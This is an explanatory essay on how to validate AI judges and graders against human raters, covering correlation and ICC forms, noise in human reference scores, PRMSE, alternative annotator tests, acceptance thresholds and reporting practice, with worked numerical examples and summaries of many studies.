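The AI's scores don't distinguish good answers from poor ones on any question. Yet across all 12 answers, Pearson r, Spearman rho and ICC(3,1) are .91, and ICC(2,1) is .92. These values are high only because both raters give more marks on questions that are worth more. Converting the scores to percentages would lower Pearson r only to .41, because the average percentage still differs between questions.

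DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, describe an automatic rater of machine translation that saw only the original sentence, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. Its pooled Pearson correlation with expert scores was .262, the 13th highest of 26 raters, presumably because it had learned which sentences are hard to translate. BLEU, a long-established measure that compares a translation with a reference version, had a pooled correlation of only .149. Among translations of the same sentence, however, the first rater scored zero and BLEU scored .196.

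To avoid this, DiIanni and Deutsch correlate the differences between translations of the same sentence. The blind rater also scored zero on this measure.

The effect is smaller but still important for language models that act as judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the results with reference scores. The pooled Pearson correlation was .47, but the correlation within prompts was .27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

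Someone who uses GPT-5 to choose the best response to a prompt gets no benefit from its ability to tell which prompts are hard. Choosing the response with GPT-5's highest score achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of the pairs.

Pooling doesn't always raise a coefficient. If the AI is too lenient on some questions and too harsh on others, the changing offset adds to the disagreement, as it did across the three courses in the study by Kim and colleagues.

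### Fixed thresholds and comparisons between datasets

On a common scale, an ICC below .50 is poor, .50 to .75 is moderate, .75 to .90 is good, and .90 or more is excellent. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* uses these labels for brain scans, and notes that researchers can raise an ICC by recruiting people whose ages differ more. The raters in the essay example would be excellent for the year group, good for the class and poor for the shortlist.

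The labels are also unstable near the boundaries. In simulations for *How many athletes are enough*, a true ICC of exactly .90 got the wrong label about half the time, even with 100 athletes. A larger sample can't fix this, because the estimate will still fall above or below the boundary by chance.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) used a Pearson correlation of at least .80 as the first test for 54 AI judges, and 36 passed. Every judge scored the same material, so their correlations can be compared with each other. But the number that passed depends on that material, and many of the 36 might have failed if the answers had been more uniform.

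A low coefficient can therefore lead researchers to reject a usable judge. Zhu criticizes a paper by Choi and colleagues for ruling out as judges any models whose reliability is under .7. Choi and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt, which helps isolate the judge's contribution, but their coefficient still depends on how much the scored samples differ.

Comparing the AI with a second human on the same answers is safer than using a fixed threshold, because a narrow range lowers both coefficients. Williamson and colleagues' framework includes this comparison but also requires a correlation of .70, whatever the range of the essays.

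The same caution applies to coefficients from different studies. The correlations with experts in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* ranged from .40 to .94. Judges with identical error could produce both values if the targets in one study were about five times as spread out as those in the other. The two groups of exam questions in the rubric study differed in spread by about that much. The health judges may still have differed in accuracy, but we can't tell which was better from the correlations alone. *Meta-analytic pooling of intraclass correlation coefficient estimates* advises against averaging ICCs from samples that differ too much.

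If a study reports the variance of its scores, readers can estimate what its ICC would be on other material:

new ICC = 1 − (1 − old ICC) × old total variance / new total variance

For the class, the total variance is 4 + 1 = 5 and the ICC is .80. For the shortlist, the total variance is 1.5, so the formula gives 1 − .20 × 5/1.5 = .33, as before. The formula assumes that the errors are equally large on both sets of answers, which may not be true if very good essays are harder to judge.

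### The reply that this is what reliability means

One defence of these coefficients is that they should depend on the targets. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) defines reliability as the ability to distinguish between patients or objects in a particular population despite measurement error, and agreement as how close the raters' scores are. An error of one point hardly matters when essays range from 0 to 10, but it can decide the winner when they all deserve between 6 and 8. On this view, the .33 for the prize shortlist is correct because the raters can't sort the shortlisted essays well.

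This reply is a good one when the validation sample resembles the material the AI will score in use. The ICC of .90 for the whole year group is the relevant figure if a school wants the AI to grade that group, but a school that wants it to choose the prizewinner should test it on shortlisted essays, where the ICC is .33. The reply doesn't justify calling a rater incapable because of one narrow sample, or ranking raters that scored different material.

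On this view, even the reliability of zero among grant reviewers may be informative. A funder choosing among excellent proposals needs to know whether reviewers can tell them apart, and a reliability of .6 across all submissions doesn't show whether they can. But the study of 25 funded proposals is weak evidence even for this narrower question, because most proposals had only three or four reviews.

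## What the human scores stand for

The experts whose scores serve as the reference for an automated rater disagree with each other. *BenGER* cites a study in which 23 graders scored the same 15 German law exams from 0 to 18. On average, the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart. If an AI were compared with only one of those graders, its coefficient could be high or low depending on the grader.

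A coefficient between an AI and a human reflects the errors of both. To separate them, psychologists use a true score, which is the average score that a very large number of equally qualified experts would give to an answer. Averaging cancels out the experts' individual random errors but not any mistake they share, so the true score may still be wrong. An expert's reliability is the share of the variance in their scores that comes from differences between the answers' true scores.

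### How noise in the human scores lowers the coefficient

Random error in either rater's scores weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between them:

observed r = true r × √(human reliability × AI reliability)

The true r is the correlation the two raters would have without random error. The formula assumes that the human's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

Suppose the true scores of a set of exam answers have a variance of 2.56, and an expert's random errors add 1.44. The expert's scores then have a total variance of 4 and a reliability of 2.56/4 = .64. If an AI gives every answer exactly its true score, its reliability and its true r are both 1, but its correlation with the expert is only √.64 = .80.

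The AI does slightly worse still on ICC(3,1), which is 2 × 2.56/(2.56 + 4) = .78. The expert's errors spread the expert's scores out more than the AI's, and this difference lowers ICC(3,1) just as it would if the AI had compressed the scale.

A second expert with the same reliability would correlate .64 with the first. In this example, the AI's correlation with the first expert can reach .80, because the limit is the square root of the human reliability. The correlation between two humans is therefore not a ceiling for the AI, although researchers sometimes call it one.

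The formula can also be rearranged to correct the observed correlation for both raters' errors. If the observed correlation is .60, the human reliability is .64 and the AI's is .90, the estimated true r is .60/√(.64 × .90) = .79. If the human reliability is underestimated, for example because it comes from a narrower set of answers, the result can exceed 1.

### One expert or the mean of several

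Averaging several experts' scores cancels some of their random error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters from the reliability of one:

reliability of the mean = k × single reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × single reliability)

For experts with a single reliability of .64, the AI that always gives the true score would get these correlations:

| Experts averaged | Reliability of their mean | AI's correlation with the mean |
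|---|---|---|
| 1 | .64 | .80 |
| 2 | .78 | .88 |
| 3 | .84 | .92 |
| 5 | .90 | .95 |
| 10 | .95 | .97 |

The AI and the answers are the same in every row. The correlation can therefore be much higher in a study that compares its AI with the average of ten experts than in a study that uses one expert, even if the two AIs are equally accurate.

### Sixteen managers and one AI judge

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score business decisions proposed by another AI. To validate Claude's scores, 16 practising managers scored ten of the decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as how well the decision was justified, giving 40 scores per rater. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of managers was .158, while the correlation between Claude's scores and the managers' mean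 scores was .715.

The paper concludes that Claude agrees with the group's opinion more consistently than any single expert agrees with another. This is not quite true, since one pair of managers had a correlation of .88. It also compares unlike things, because the managers' mean contains far less random error than one manager's scores. A fairer benchmark is the correlation between one manager and the mean of the other 15. If all the managers correlate about equally with one another, this can be estimated from the .158:

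| Comparison | Spearman rho |
|---|---|
| Two managers, on average | .158 |
| One manager and the mean of the other 15 (estimated) | about .34 |
| Claude and the mean of all 16 | .715 |

Claude still comes out ahead, so it probably predicted the group's ranking better than a typical manager did. But that doesn't make it a better judge than an expert, because a manager who notices a flaw the others miss will correlate poorly with their mean, and an AI that repeats conventional opinion will correlate well with it.

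Claude also scored lower than the managers, averaging 3.53 to their 4.58, and only 57.5% of its scores were within one point of the managers' mean. The managers' averages on all four criteria were between 4.45 and 4.66, near the top of the scale, and this narrow range may explain much of their low agreement.

The sample was also small, and its 40 scores weren't independent because they came from only ten decisions. For single criteria, the correlation ranged from .915 for quality of justification to .530 for practicality, and with ten decisions the .530 was not statistically significant.

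### Average-measure ICCs

The Spearman-Brown formula also converts a single-measure ICC, such as ICC(3,1), into an average-measure one, such as ICC(3,k). An ICC(3,1) of .31 for two raters becomes an ICC(3,2) of 2 × .31/1.31 = .47, although the raters have not changed.

This is probably what happened in Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Supervised Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Lifestyle Management*. The researchers trained a language model to answer questions from prostate-cancer patients about diet, exercise and similar topics. Two other models acted as referees and scored the answers. Three specialists also scored a sample of 50 answers, on the same five qualities. The last column converts each ICC(3,k) to a single measure on the assumption that k is 2, since the paper doesn't give k:

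| Comparison | Pearson r | ICC(3,k) | ICC(3,1) if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and AI referees | .367 | .474 | .31 |
| The two AI referees | .527 | .689 | .53 |
| Experts 1 and 2 | .471 | .413 | .26 |
| Experts 1 and 3 | .394 | .332 | .20 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | .458 | .431 | .27 |

The consistency ICC of .474 can exceed the Pearson r of .367 because it applies to the average of an expert's score and an AI's. The ICC for single ratings is .31, and that type can't be higher than a positive Pearson r. The .31 is also more relevant, because nobody planned to average the two scores, and the AI referees scored answers to 2,500 questions without the experts.

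The experts' figures are harder to explain. If k is 2, their low ICCs would require one expert's scores to be about 3.3 times as spread out as the other's in the first pair of experts, 3.7 times in the second and 3.0 times in the third. Three experts can't differ in this way, because if the widest spread is 3.7 times the narrowest, the third expert's spread can't differ from both by a factor of three or more. The researchers probably calculated these ICCs differently from the one for the AI referees.

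This affects the comparison between humans and AI. The experts and the AI referees agreed more than any two experts did when measured by ICC(3,k), but less than any two experts did when measured by Pearson r, which is the safer comparison.

### The human-human coefficient as a benchmark

The simplest way to allow for noise in the human scores is to compare the AI with a second human. If two experts' scores correlate only .50, an AI whose scores correlate .50 with one expert's may be as good as the other expert. The two coefficients are comparable only if they are the same statistic, such as Pearson r or ICC(2,1), and use the same answers and the same number of scores on each side.

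Small differences in the unit can reverse the result. Suppose three experts correlate .64 with one another, and an AI is exactly as accurate as each of them:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One expert and another expert | .64 |
| One expert and the mean of the other two | .71 |
| The AI and the mean of two experts | .71 |
| The AI and the mean of all three experts | .73 |
| One expert and the mean of all three, including that expert | .87 |

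The fair way to compare the AI with an expert is to leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the AI with the mean of the rest. This gives .71 for both. Comparing the AI's .73 with the .64 would make the AI look better than an expert, and comparing it with the .87 would make it look worse. The .87 is inflated because each expert's own errors are part of the mean.

Even a fair comparison of averages can hide where the AI goes wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, argue that an AI can seem to match people when many of the human labels are uncertain. One of their datasets, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and five people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers divided the pairs by how many people agreed, and had Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, label each pair 20 times.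 The coefficient is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does and works with any number of raters:

| Sentence pairs | Among the five people | Human majority and AI majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | .70 | .72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | .83 |
| Four of the five agreed (25%) | .39 | .66 |
| Fewer agreed (16%) | .04 | .37 |

Overall, the AI seems to agree with people as well as they agree with one another. On the clearest pairs it falls well short.

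Part of this contrast comes from the method. The human value had to be 1.00 because the researchers selected those pairs for having all five people agree. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with them now and then. The two columns also have different units, since a majority of five people is less noisy than one person.

When all five people independently chose the same label, the AI's majority label differed from theirs on 11% of pairs in MNLI and on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. Random human error is unlikely to explain mismatches with a unanimous label, so most of them were probably the AI's mistakes.

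Uncertain items can't reveal such mistakes. If two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, any third answer matches exactly one of them, so a coin flip matches each person at least as often as they match each other. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement.

### Estimating accuracy for the true score

Researchers in essay scoring also use the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It estimates how accurately the AI predicts the true score, which nobody can observe directly.

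The method needs some answers with scores from two experts. If the experts are equally reliable and their errors are independent, half the variance of the differences between their scores estimates the error variance of one expert. The researcher then subtracts this from two quantities. One is the mean squared error between the AI and a single expert, which contains the expert's errors as well as the AI's. The other is the variance of that expert's scores:

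PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error − human error variance) / (human variance − human error variance)

The result is 1 if the AI always gives the true score. It is 0 if the AI is no better than giving every answer the average true score, and it can be negative if the AI is worse than that.

Suppose an AI's scores equal the true scores plus random errors with a variance of 0.64. The true scores have a variance of 2.56, as before, and the researcher compares the AI with either of two experts:

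| Expert | Human error variance | Pearson r | Mean squared error | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful | 1.44 | .72 | 2.08 | .75 |
| More careful | 0.64 | .80 | 1.28 | .75 |

When the expert is more careful, Pearson r rises even though the AI hasn't changed, while PRMSE stays at .75. In 2020, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues at ETS found in simulations that the usual coefficients for one scoring system also varied with the quality of the human raters, while PRMSE was much more stable.

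PRMSE can also be calculated for the experts. The less careful expert has a PRMSE of 1 − 1.44/2.56 = .44, so the AI's scores are closer to the true scores than that expert's are. The more careful expert has a PRMSE of .75, the same as the AI.

An offset lowers PRMSE, just as it lowers ICC(2,1). If the AI also scored every answer one point too low, its PRMSE would fall from .75 to .36. Someone who plans to subtract the offset should do so before calculating PRMSE.

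The main practical difficulty is estimating the human error variance. With 50 double-scored answers and the less careful kind of expert, the uncertainty in that estimate alone would give the .75 a standard error of about .09. PRMSE also depends on the spread of the targets, because the variance of the true scores is in the denominator.

### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who need thousands of scores may only want to know whether an AI can do the work of one of their human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for this and recommends using a sample of 50 to 100 items. The test requires at least three people to have scored the same sample.

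The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person's score and the AI's score with those of the people who remain. Suppose three experts give an answer 6, 7 and 4, and the AI gives it 7. When the test leaves out the expert who gave 4, the remaining scores are 6 and 7. The AI's score is closer to them than the expert's, so the AI wins on this answer. When the test leaves out the expert who gave 6, the remaining scores are 7 and 4. The root mean square difference from them is 1.6 for the expert's score and 2.1 for the AI's, so the expert wins.

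For each expert, the researcher calculates the share of answers on which the AI was at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert was at least as close as the AI. The AI beats that expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of AI scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of .20 when the human raters are experts, .15 for trained workers and .10 for crowd-workers. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the experts after a correction for running several tests.

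The allowance means that an AI can pass even if the experts do better. Suppose the AI is closer on 25 of 100 answers, the expert is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Ties count for both, so the shares are .70 for the AI and .75 for the expert. With an allowance of .20, the AI beats this expert (p = .02, before the correction). Passing supports the claim that the AI is good enough for the price, not that it is as accurate as an expert.

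Calderon and colleagues tried six language models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Two of the datasets show why a correlation can't replace the test. In one, people rated the quality of prompts written for AI models, and in the other they scored features of skin lesions in photographs:

| Dataset | Average Pearson r between people | Model | Model's Pearson r | Share of people it beat |
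|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | .41 | GPT-4o mini | .46 | 92% |
| Prompts | .41 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | .44 | 31% |
| Skin lesions | .77 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | .73 | 100% |
| Skin lesions | .77 | GPT-4o | .67 | 0% |

GPT-4o mini passed with a correlation of .46, even though GPT-4o failed with .67. People agreed much less about the prompts, so it was easier for a model to do as well as a single human rater.

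The test compares the scores themselves, so an AI can fail because its scores are offset or compressed. If only the order matters, the researcher can convert the scores to ranks first.

The test has other weaknesses. An AI may fail only because the sample is too small, or pass because the people were careless. It may also pass without telling good work from bad. On a benchmark of text summaries, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the original text. Mistral 7B gave similarly high scores and passed for this quality, although its correlation with the human scores across all four qualities was only .12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer scores more weight in such cases.

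The original test also requires the same people to score all the items, which isn't possible in many projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human scores each, replaces one of each item's scores with the AI's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The AI passes if the researcher can be 95% confident that the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%.

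AI models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that told them to reason step by step, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly (alpha = .90).

One dataset of images had known correct labels, which made it possible to check the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works, though only for simple images that people label correctly 94% of the time.

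When people hardly agree, replacing one of them with a random number generator makes little difference. In simulations, random labels began to pass the test once human agreement fell below .1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only where agreement is at least .2. The 16 managers, whose average correlation was .158, would probably not meet this standard.

Neither version of the test can detect a mistake that the experts share, nor can PRMSE or the human benchmark. Answers with known scores, like the anchors in the Taiwanese exam study, can reveal some of these mistakes.

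### When the experts disagree for good reasons

All these methods treat disagreement between people mainly as error. This makes sense when experts apply a detailed marking scheme, but less sense when people judge something like readability or offensiveness. If half the readers give a text 2 for readability and the other half give it 4, the average is 3, which no reader gave.

An AI that always gives 3 would look accurate against this average. For such judgements, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the full distributions of the AI's scores and people's scores.

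Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed their test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. For researchers who want the AI to represent a range of views, they suggest a stricter test that also fails an AI if it makes the scores agree too closely. Alternatively, researchers can run the test separately within each group, which requires at least three scores per item from every group.

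## Choosing a target and reporting the result

An AI grader may be good enough to shortlist essays for a prize but too inaccurate to decide who fails an exam. A validation should therefore start from what people will do with the scores.

### Absolute and relative inferences

The guidelines by ten Hove and colleagues divide these uses into two kinds. An absolute inference compares a score with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark or the score that qualifies a patient for treatment. A relative inference depends only on where a target stands among the others, as in a ranking or a correlation.

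An offset changes the scores but not their relative positions, so the guidelines recommend an absolute-agreement ICC for inferences about the scores themselves and a consistency ICC for inferences about relative position.

They cover only ICCs, so anyone planning a relative use of the scores should also ask whether the distances between scores matter. ICC(3,1) is suitable if those distances must be preserved in points. Pearson's r is enough if any linear rescaling of the scores would be acceptable, and Spearman's rho is enough if only their order matters.

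The guidelines ask three more questions:

- Did each rater score several targets? If every rater scored only one, nobody can separate offsets from other errors, and the choice between the two kinds of ICC disappears.
- Will people use one rater's score or an average? The answer depends on later practice, not on the validation study. In one of their examples, two raters assessed each trainee clinician's communication skills, but in practice a single rater will decide whether a trainee's skills are sufficient. The right coefficient is ICC(A,1).
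- Did every rater score every target? If not, offsets affect even relative inferences.

The last question matters when an AI and a human divide the work. Suppose rater A from the worked example scores half of a large batch and the human scores the other half, so that a student's position depends partly on who scored the answer. Under the guidelines, with one score per answer, a share q of the raters' variance counts as error, where q is the proportion of pairs of answers that have different raters, here about one half. With the earlier variances of 2.5 for answers, 4.5 for raters and 0 for the residual, the coefficient is 2.5/(2.5 + 0.5 × 4.5) = .53. It would be 1 if the same rater scored everything and .36 if every answer had a different rater.

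### Six uses of AI scores

| Use | Kind of match needed | Main coefficient | Companion measure | Failure the coefficient could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Association | Spearman rho between the models' average scores | Mean difference from human scores, for each model | The judge favours one model |
| Pass mark | Absolute agreement | ICC(2,1) | Rates of wrong passes and wrong fails | Many wrong decisions near the pass mark |
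| Harm score that triggers review | Absolute agreement | ICC(2,1) | Share of serious cases missed | Serious cases fall below the threshold |
| Tracking an average over time | Consistency | ICC(3,1) | Mean difference on a fixed set of human-scored answers | The offset drifts |
| Replacing one of two human graders | Absolute agreement | ICC(2,1), compared with its value for the two humans | Averages and spreads of all three graders | The grading standard changes |
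| Variable in a correlational study | Association | Pearson r | Correlation between the AI's errors and the other variable | The AI's errors create or hide a relationship |

If the goal is to rank models, an offset in the automated rater's scores is harmless as long as it is the same for every model. Spearman's rho changes only when two models swap places, so it can miss a bias that is too small to reorder this set but large enough to reorder models with closer scores. Comparing the offsets model by model would reveal this bias.

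When a rater is used to choose the best of several responses to the same prompt, the relevant correlation is the one within prompts. In a pilot by Landesberg, a judge's scores had an overall correlation of .70 with the reference scores, but choosing the response it scored highest achieved 2.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Landesberg suggests that choosing among four responses becomes useful when the correlation within prompts reaches about .4.

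When there is a pass mark, the errors that matter are wrong passes and wrong fails. Sunkavalli applied a cut-off of 600 out of 1,000 to the Brazilian essays. The model Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, giving them failing scores when their human scores were high enough to pass. Correcting the offset with 100 human-scored essays reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%. On one set of English essays, uncorrected models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, while a second trained human wrongly failed 4%.

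Counting errors by direction also helps people fix them. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short answers against ten-item checklists. Its pass or fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark. It marked 10.4% of missing items as present and 0.1% of present items as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might remove many of the errors.

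Ten Hove and colleagues suggest that an ICC calculated for the specific pass mark may be more useful than a general one. But such an index does not measure the share of correct decisions. Zhu calculated a related index, which treats the choice of checklist items as a source of error, and it was only .54 to .68 even though all the verdicts were correct.

A harm score needs a separate count of missed cases because serious cases are usually rare. If 20 of 1,000 conversations deserve review and a judge misses nine of them, it can still be right 99.1% of the time. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, warn that a judge can rank models correctly while scoring critical failures as minor. They compared small judge models with a GPT-5 judge. The smallest gave a low rating or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. Two larger ones did so for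 about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it judged again. The comparison had no human scores, so these rates don't include serious cases that GPT-5 also missed.

Estimating a miss rate takes many serious cases. If a judge misses two out of 20, the 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from 1% to 32%. Lowering the threshold catches more serious cases but sends more harmless ones to review. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that comparing two judges at their default thresholds is therefore arbitrary. It is fairer to set the thresholds so that both judges send the same number of cases to review.

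When a team tracks an average over time, a constant offset in the judge's scores cancels out, as it did for the gains between drafts. But a changing offset can distort the trend. Suppose the true average quality of a chatbot's answers rises from 6.5 to 6.8. If the judge initially scores half a point too high and an update then removes this offset, its average falls from 7.0 to 6.8, and the improvement looks like a decline. Compression of the judge's scores would also shrink a real rise, so ICC(3,1), which penalizes compression, suits this case better than Pearson r.

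*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the product by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-scored answers. A change in the product can't affect those old answers, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In simulated monitoring with real scores, the method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. The usual practice of repeating a 5% significance test after every new score gave a false alarm in 75% of runs without any change, because each test is another chance for one.

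Comparing average scores isn't enough if people also use the scores to select items. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three models as judges of research proposals. The newer Mistral model was slightly more lenient on average, but 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Because 93% of the scores were the same number, much of that change may come from how the researchers broke ties.

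An AI that replaces one of two human graders should agree with the remaining grader about as well as the replaced grader did. The average and spread of its scores need a separate check, particularly if the humans agree poorly. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), AI models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers rate papers from 1 to 4. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's estimates of each paper's percentile had a Spearman correlation of .44 with the average of two human reviewers, while a third human's ratings had a correlation of .23 with that average. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −.01 to .42, so Opus was probably at least as good as a human at ranking the papers.

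The ratings themselves were much less useful. Twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while people gave a 1 or a 4 in 12 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. Replacing a human reviewer's ratings with these would bring the papers' average ratings closer together and make the papers harder to tell apart.

In a correlational study, a constant offset or uniform compression of the scores doesn't affect the result, and random error weakens it in a predictable way. Errors related to the other variable are more dangerous. Suppose a researcher asks whether students who read more write better, and the AI overrates long essays. If keen readers write longer essays, the AI's errors will make the relationship look stronger than it is. The researcher can check for this by correlating the differences between AI and human scores with reading time.

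### Setting an acceptance level

The cost of wrong decisions gives a starting point for choosing a target. Suppose human grading costs a school $8 more per exam than AI grading, and each student the AI wrongly fails costs the school $200 in appeals and resits. If we ignore wrong passes and treat the human grade as correct, the AI saves money only when it wrongly fails fewer than 4% of students. A school that also counts the harm to students would set a lower limit.

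This limit can be converted into an ICC. If the two graders' scores are normally distributed with the same average and spread, and the pass mark is at that average, an ICC of .90 means that they disagree about 14% of students. Half of these, or 7% of all students, are wrong fails. Reducing wrong fails to 4% would take an ICC of about .97. If the pass mark were far from the average, a lower ICC would be enough.

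The estimate must also be precise enough to show that the target is met. If the AI wrongly fails four of 200 students in a trial, the rate is 2%, but the 95% interval extends to 5%, so the school can't rule out a rate above its limit. With 12 of 600, the rate is still 2%, but the interval ends at about 3.5%, which is within the limit. For a coefficient, the lower end of the interval must be above the required level.

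Researchers should set the target level, and the rule for applying it, before they see the data. Sunkavalli preregistered the claim that the models would be as accurate as a second trained human, but did not specify how many of the four sets of English essays this had to hold for. The best model had a smaller typical error than the second human on one set and a larger one on the other three. Sunkavalli disclosed the ambiguity and counted the claim as unsupported, but a less careful researcher could have reported success.

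Many studies use verbal labels instead. The common scale with boundaries at .50, .75 and .90 comes from Koo and Li. They also wrote that no standard value for acceptable reliability exists, and that the labels should describe the confidence interval. In their example, an ICC of .932 with an interval of .879 to .965 is "good" to "excellent".

Other studies attach different labels to the same values. Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, compared three models with human reviewers of conference abstracts, using bands that start at .20, .40, .60 and .80:

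| ICC | Label in Koo and Li | Label in Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom |
|---|---|---|
| .45 | Poor | Moderate |
| .65 | Moderate | Good |
| .81 | Good | Excellent |

*Utilization of large language models in decision-making for sustainability in radiology* describes an ICC of .702 as good, though Koo and Li would call it moderate. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* describes .81 as near-perfect.

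Averaging across raters can further raise the label given to an ICC. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, three people rated how humane AI answers were. From the same ratings, the study reports an ICC of .535 for one rater, which it labels moderate, and .775 for the average of all three, which it labels excellent.

A label also doesn't show whether a rater is good enough for the job. The school in the example would reject a grader with an ICC of .90, while someone choosing which essays to read first might accept .60. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a set of documentation questions for AI judges, similarly treats "good enough" as dependent on the task, and asks users to consider what harm incorrect scores could cause.

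### What to report

Readers need these details to interpret a coefficient:

- **Form and notation.** "ICC = .80" could mean consistency or absolute agreement, so researchers should give the full label in either notation, such as ICC(3,1) or ICC(C,1).
- **Single or average measure.** If it is an average measure, readers also need the number of scores in each average.
- **Numbers of targets and raters.** These should come with an explanation of how the researchers chose them.
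- **95% confidence interval.** A note should say whether it applies only to these raters or also to others like them.
- **Average and standard deviation of each rater's scores.** With these, Pearson r and the number of targets, readers can calculate both ICCs for a pair of raters. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend reporting all the variance components for a similar reason, so that others can derive the ICC that suits their own use.
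- **Model and prompt version.** This includes the exact model, the date of access, settings such as temperature, the full prompt and any threshold.

Chehbouni and colleagues criticise studies that identify the model only as "ChatGPT" or omit the settings and parts of the prompt. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, argues that a validation applies only to the complete combination of model, prompt, rubric, scale, settings and threshold.

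Guo's results support this. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at .73, but the share of papers that each version rated 3 or 4 differed by 44 percentage points. On another 24 papers, Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 still rated 92% of them 3 or 4, and Opus 5.5 rated only 12% that highly. Removing a sentence from the prompt that warned against inflating or deflating scores raised the share of papers rated 3 or 4 by 8 to 21 points in the four models tested.

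### Two coefficients in a story-scoring study

In *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research*, Kurry, Delichte and colleagues (2026) asked 60 students to work pictures of hieroglyphics, a spaceship and a maze into a letter excusing a late paper. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored every letter for originality, coherence and elaboration. Two people scored 30 of the letters, chosen at random.

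The ICC(2,1) between the two models was .67, with a 95% interval of .51 to .79. The ICC(3,1) between the models' scores and the average human score was .50, with an interval of .18 to .73. These values are not enough to conclude that the models agreed with each other better than with people, because they also differ in several other ways, including the form of ICC.

Any offset between the models lowers the .67, but an offset between the models and people does not affect the .50. If the models were much more lenient than people, their absolute agreement with people could be far below .50. Readers can't calculate it because the results give the average and spread of the models' scores but not of the human scores.

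The second comparison also used an average of two people's scores, which contains less random error than one person's. It included only half the stories, which may have varied more or less in quality than the full set. The intervals overlap widely.

The researchers then averaged the two models' scores and correlated the average with other measures of creativity. Neither coefficient exactly fits this use, which depends on the relative standing of averaged scores. The consistency of the average is probably about .80 or higher, since an ICC(2,1) of .67 becomes .80 for the mean of two raters. Random disagreement between the models would then weaken a correlation by only about a tenth, so it can't explain the correlation of −.03 between the story scores and an inventory of creative activities. Errors that both models share might contribute, and only the comparison with people could reveal those.
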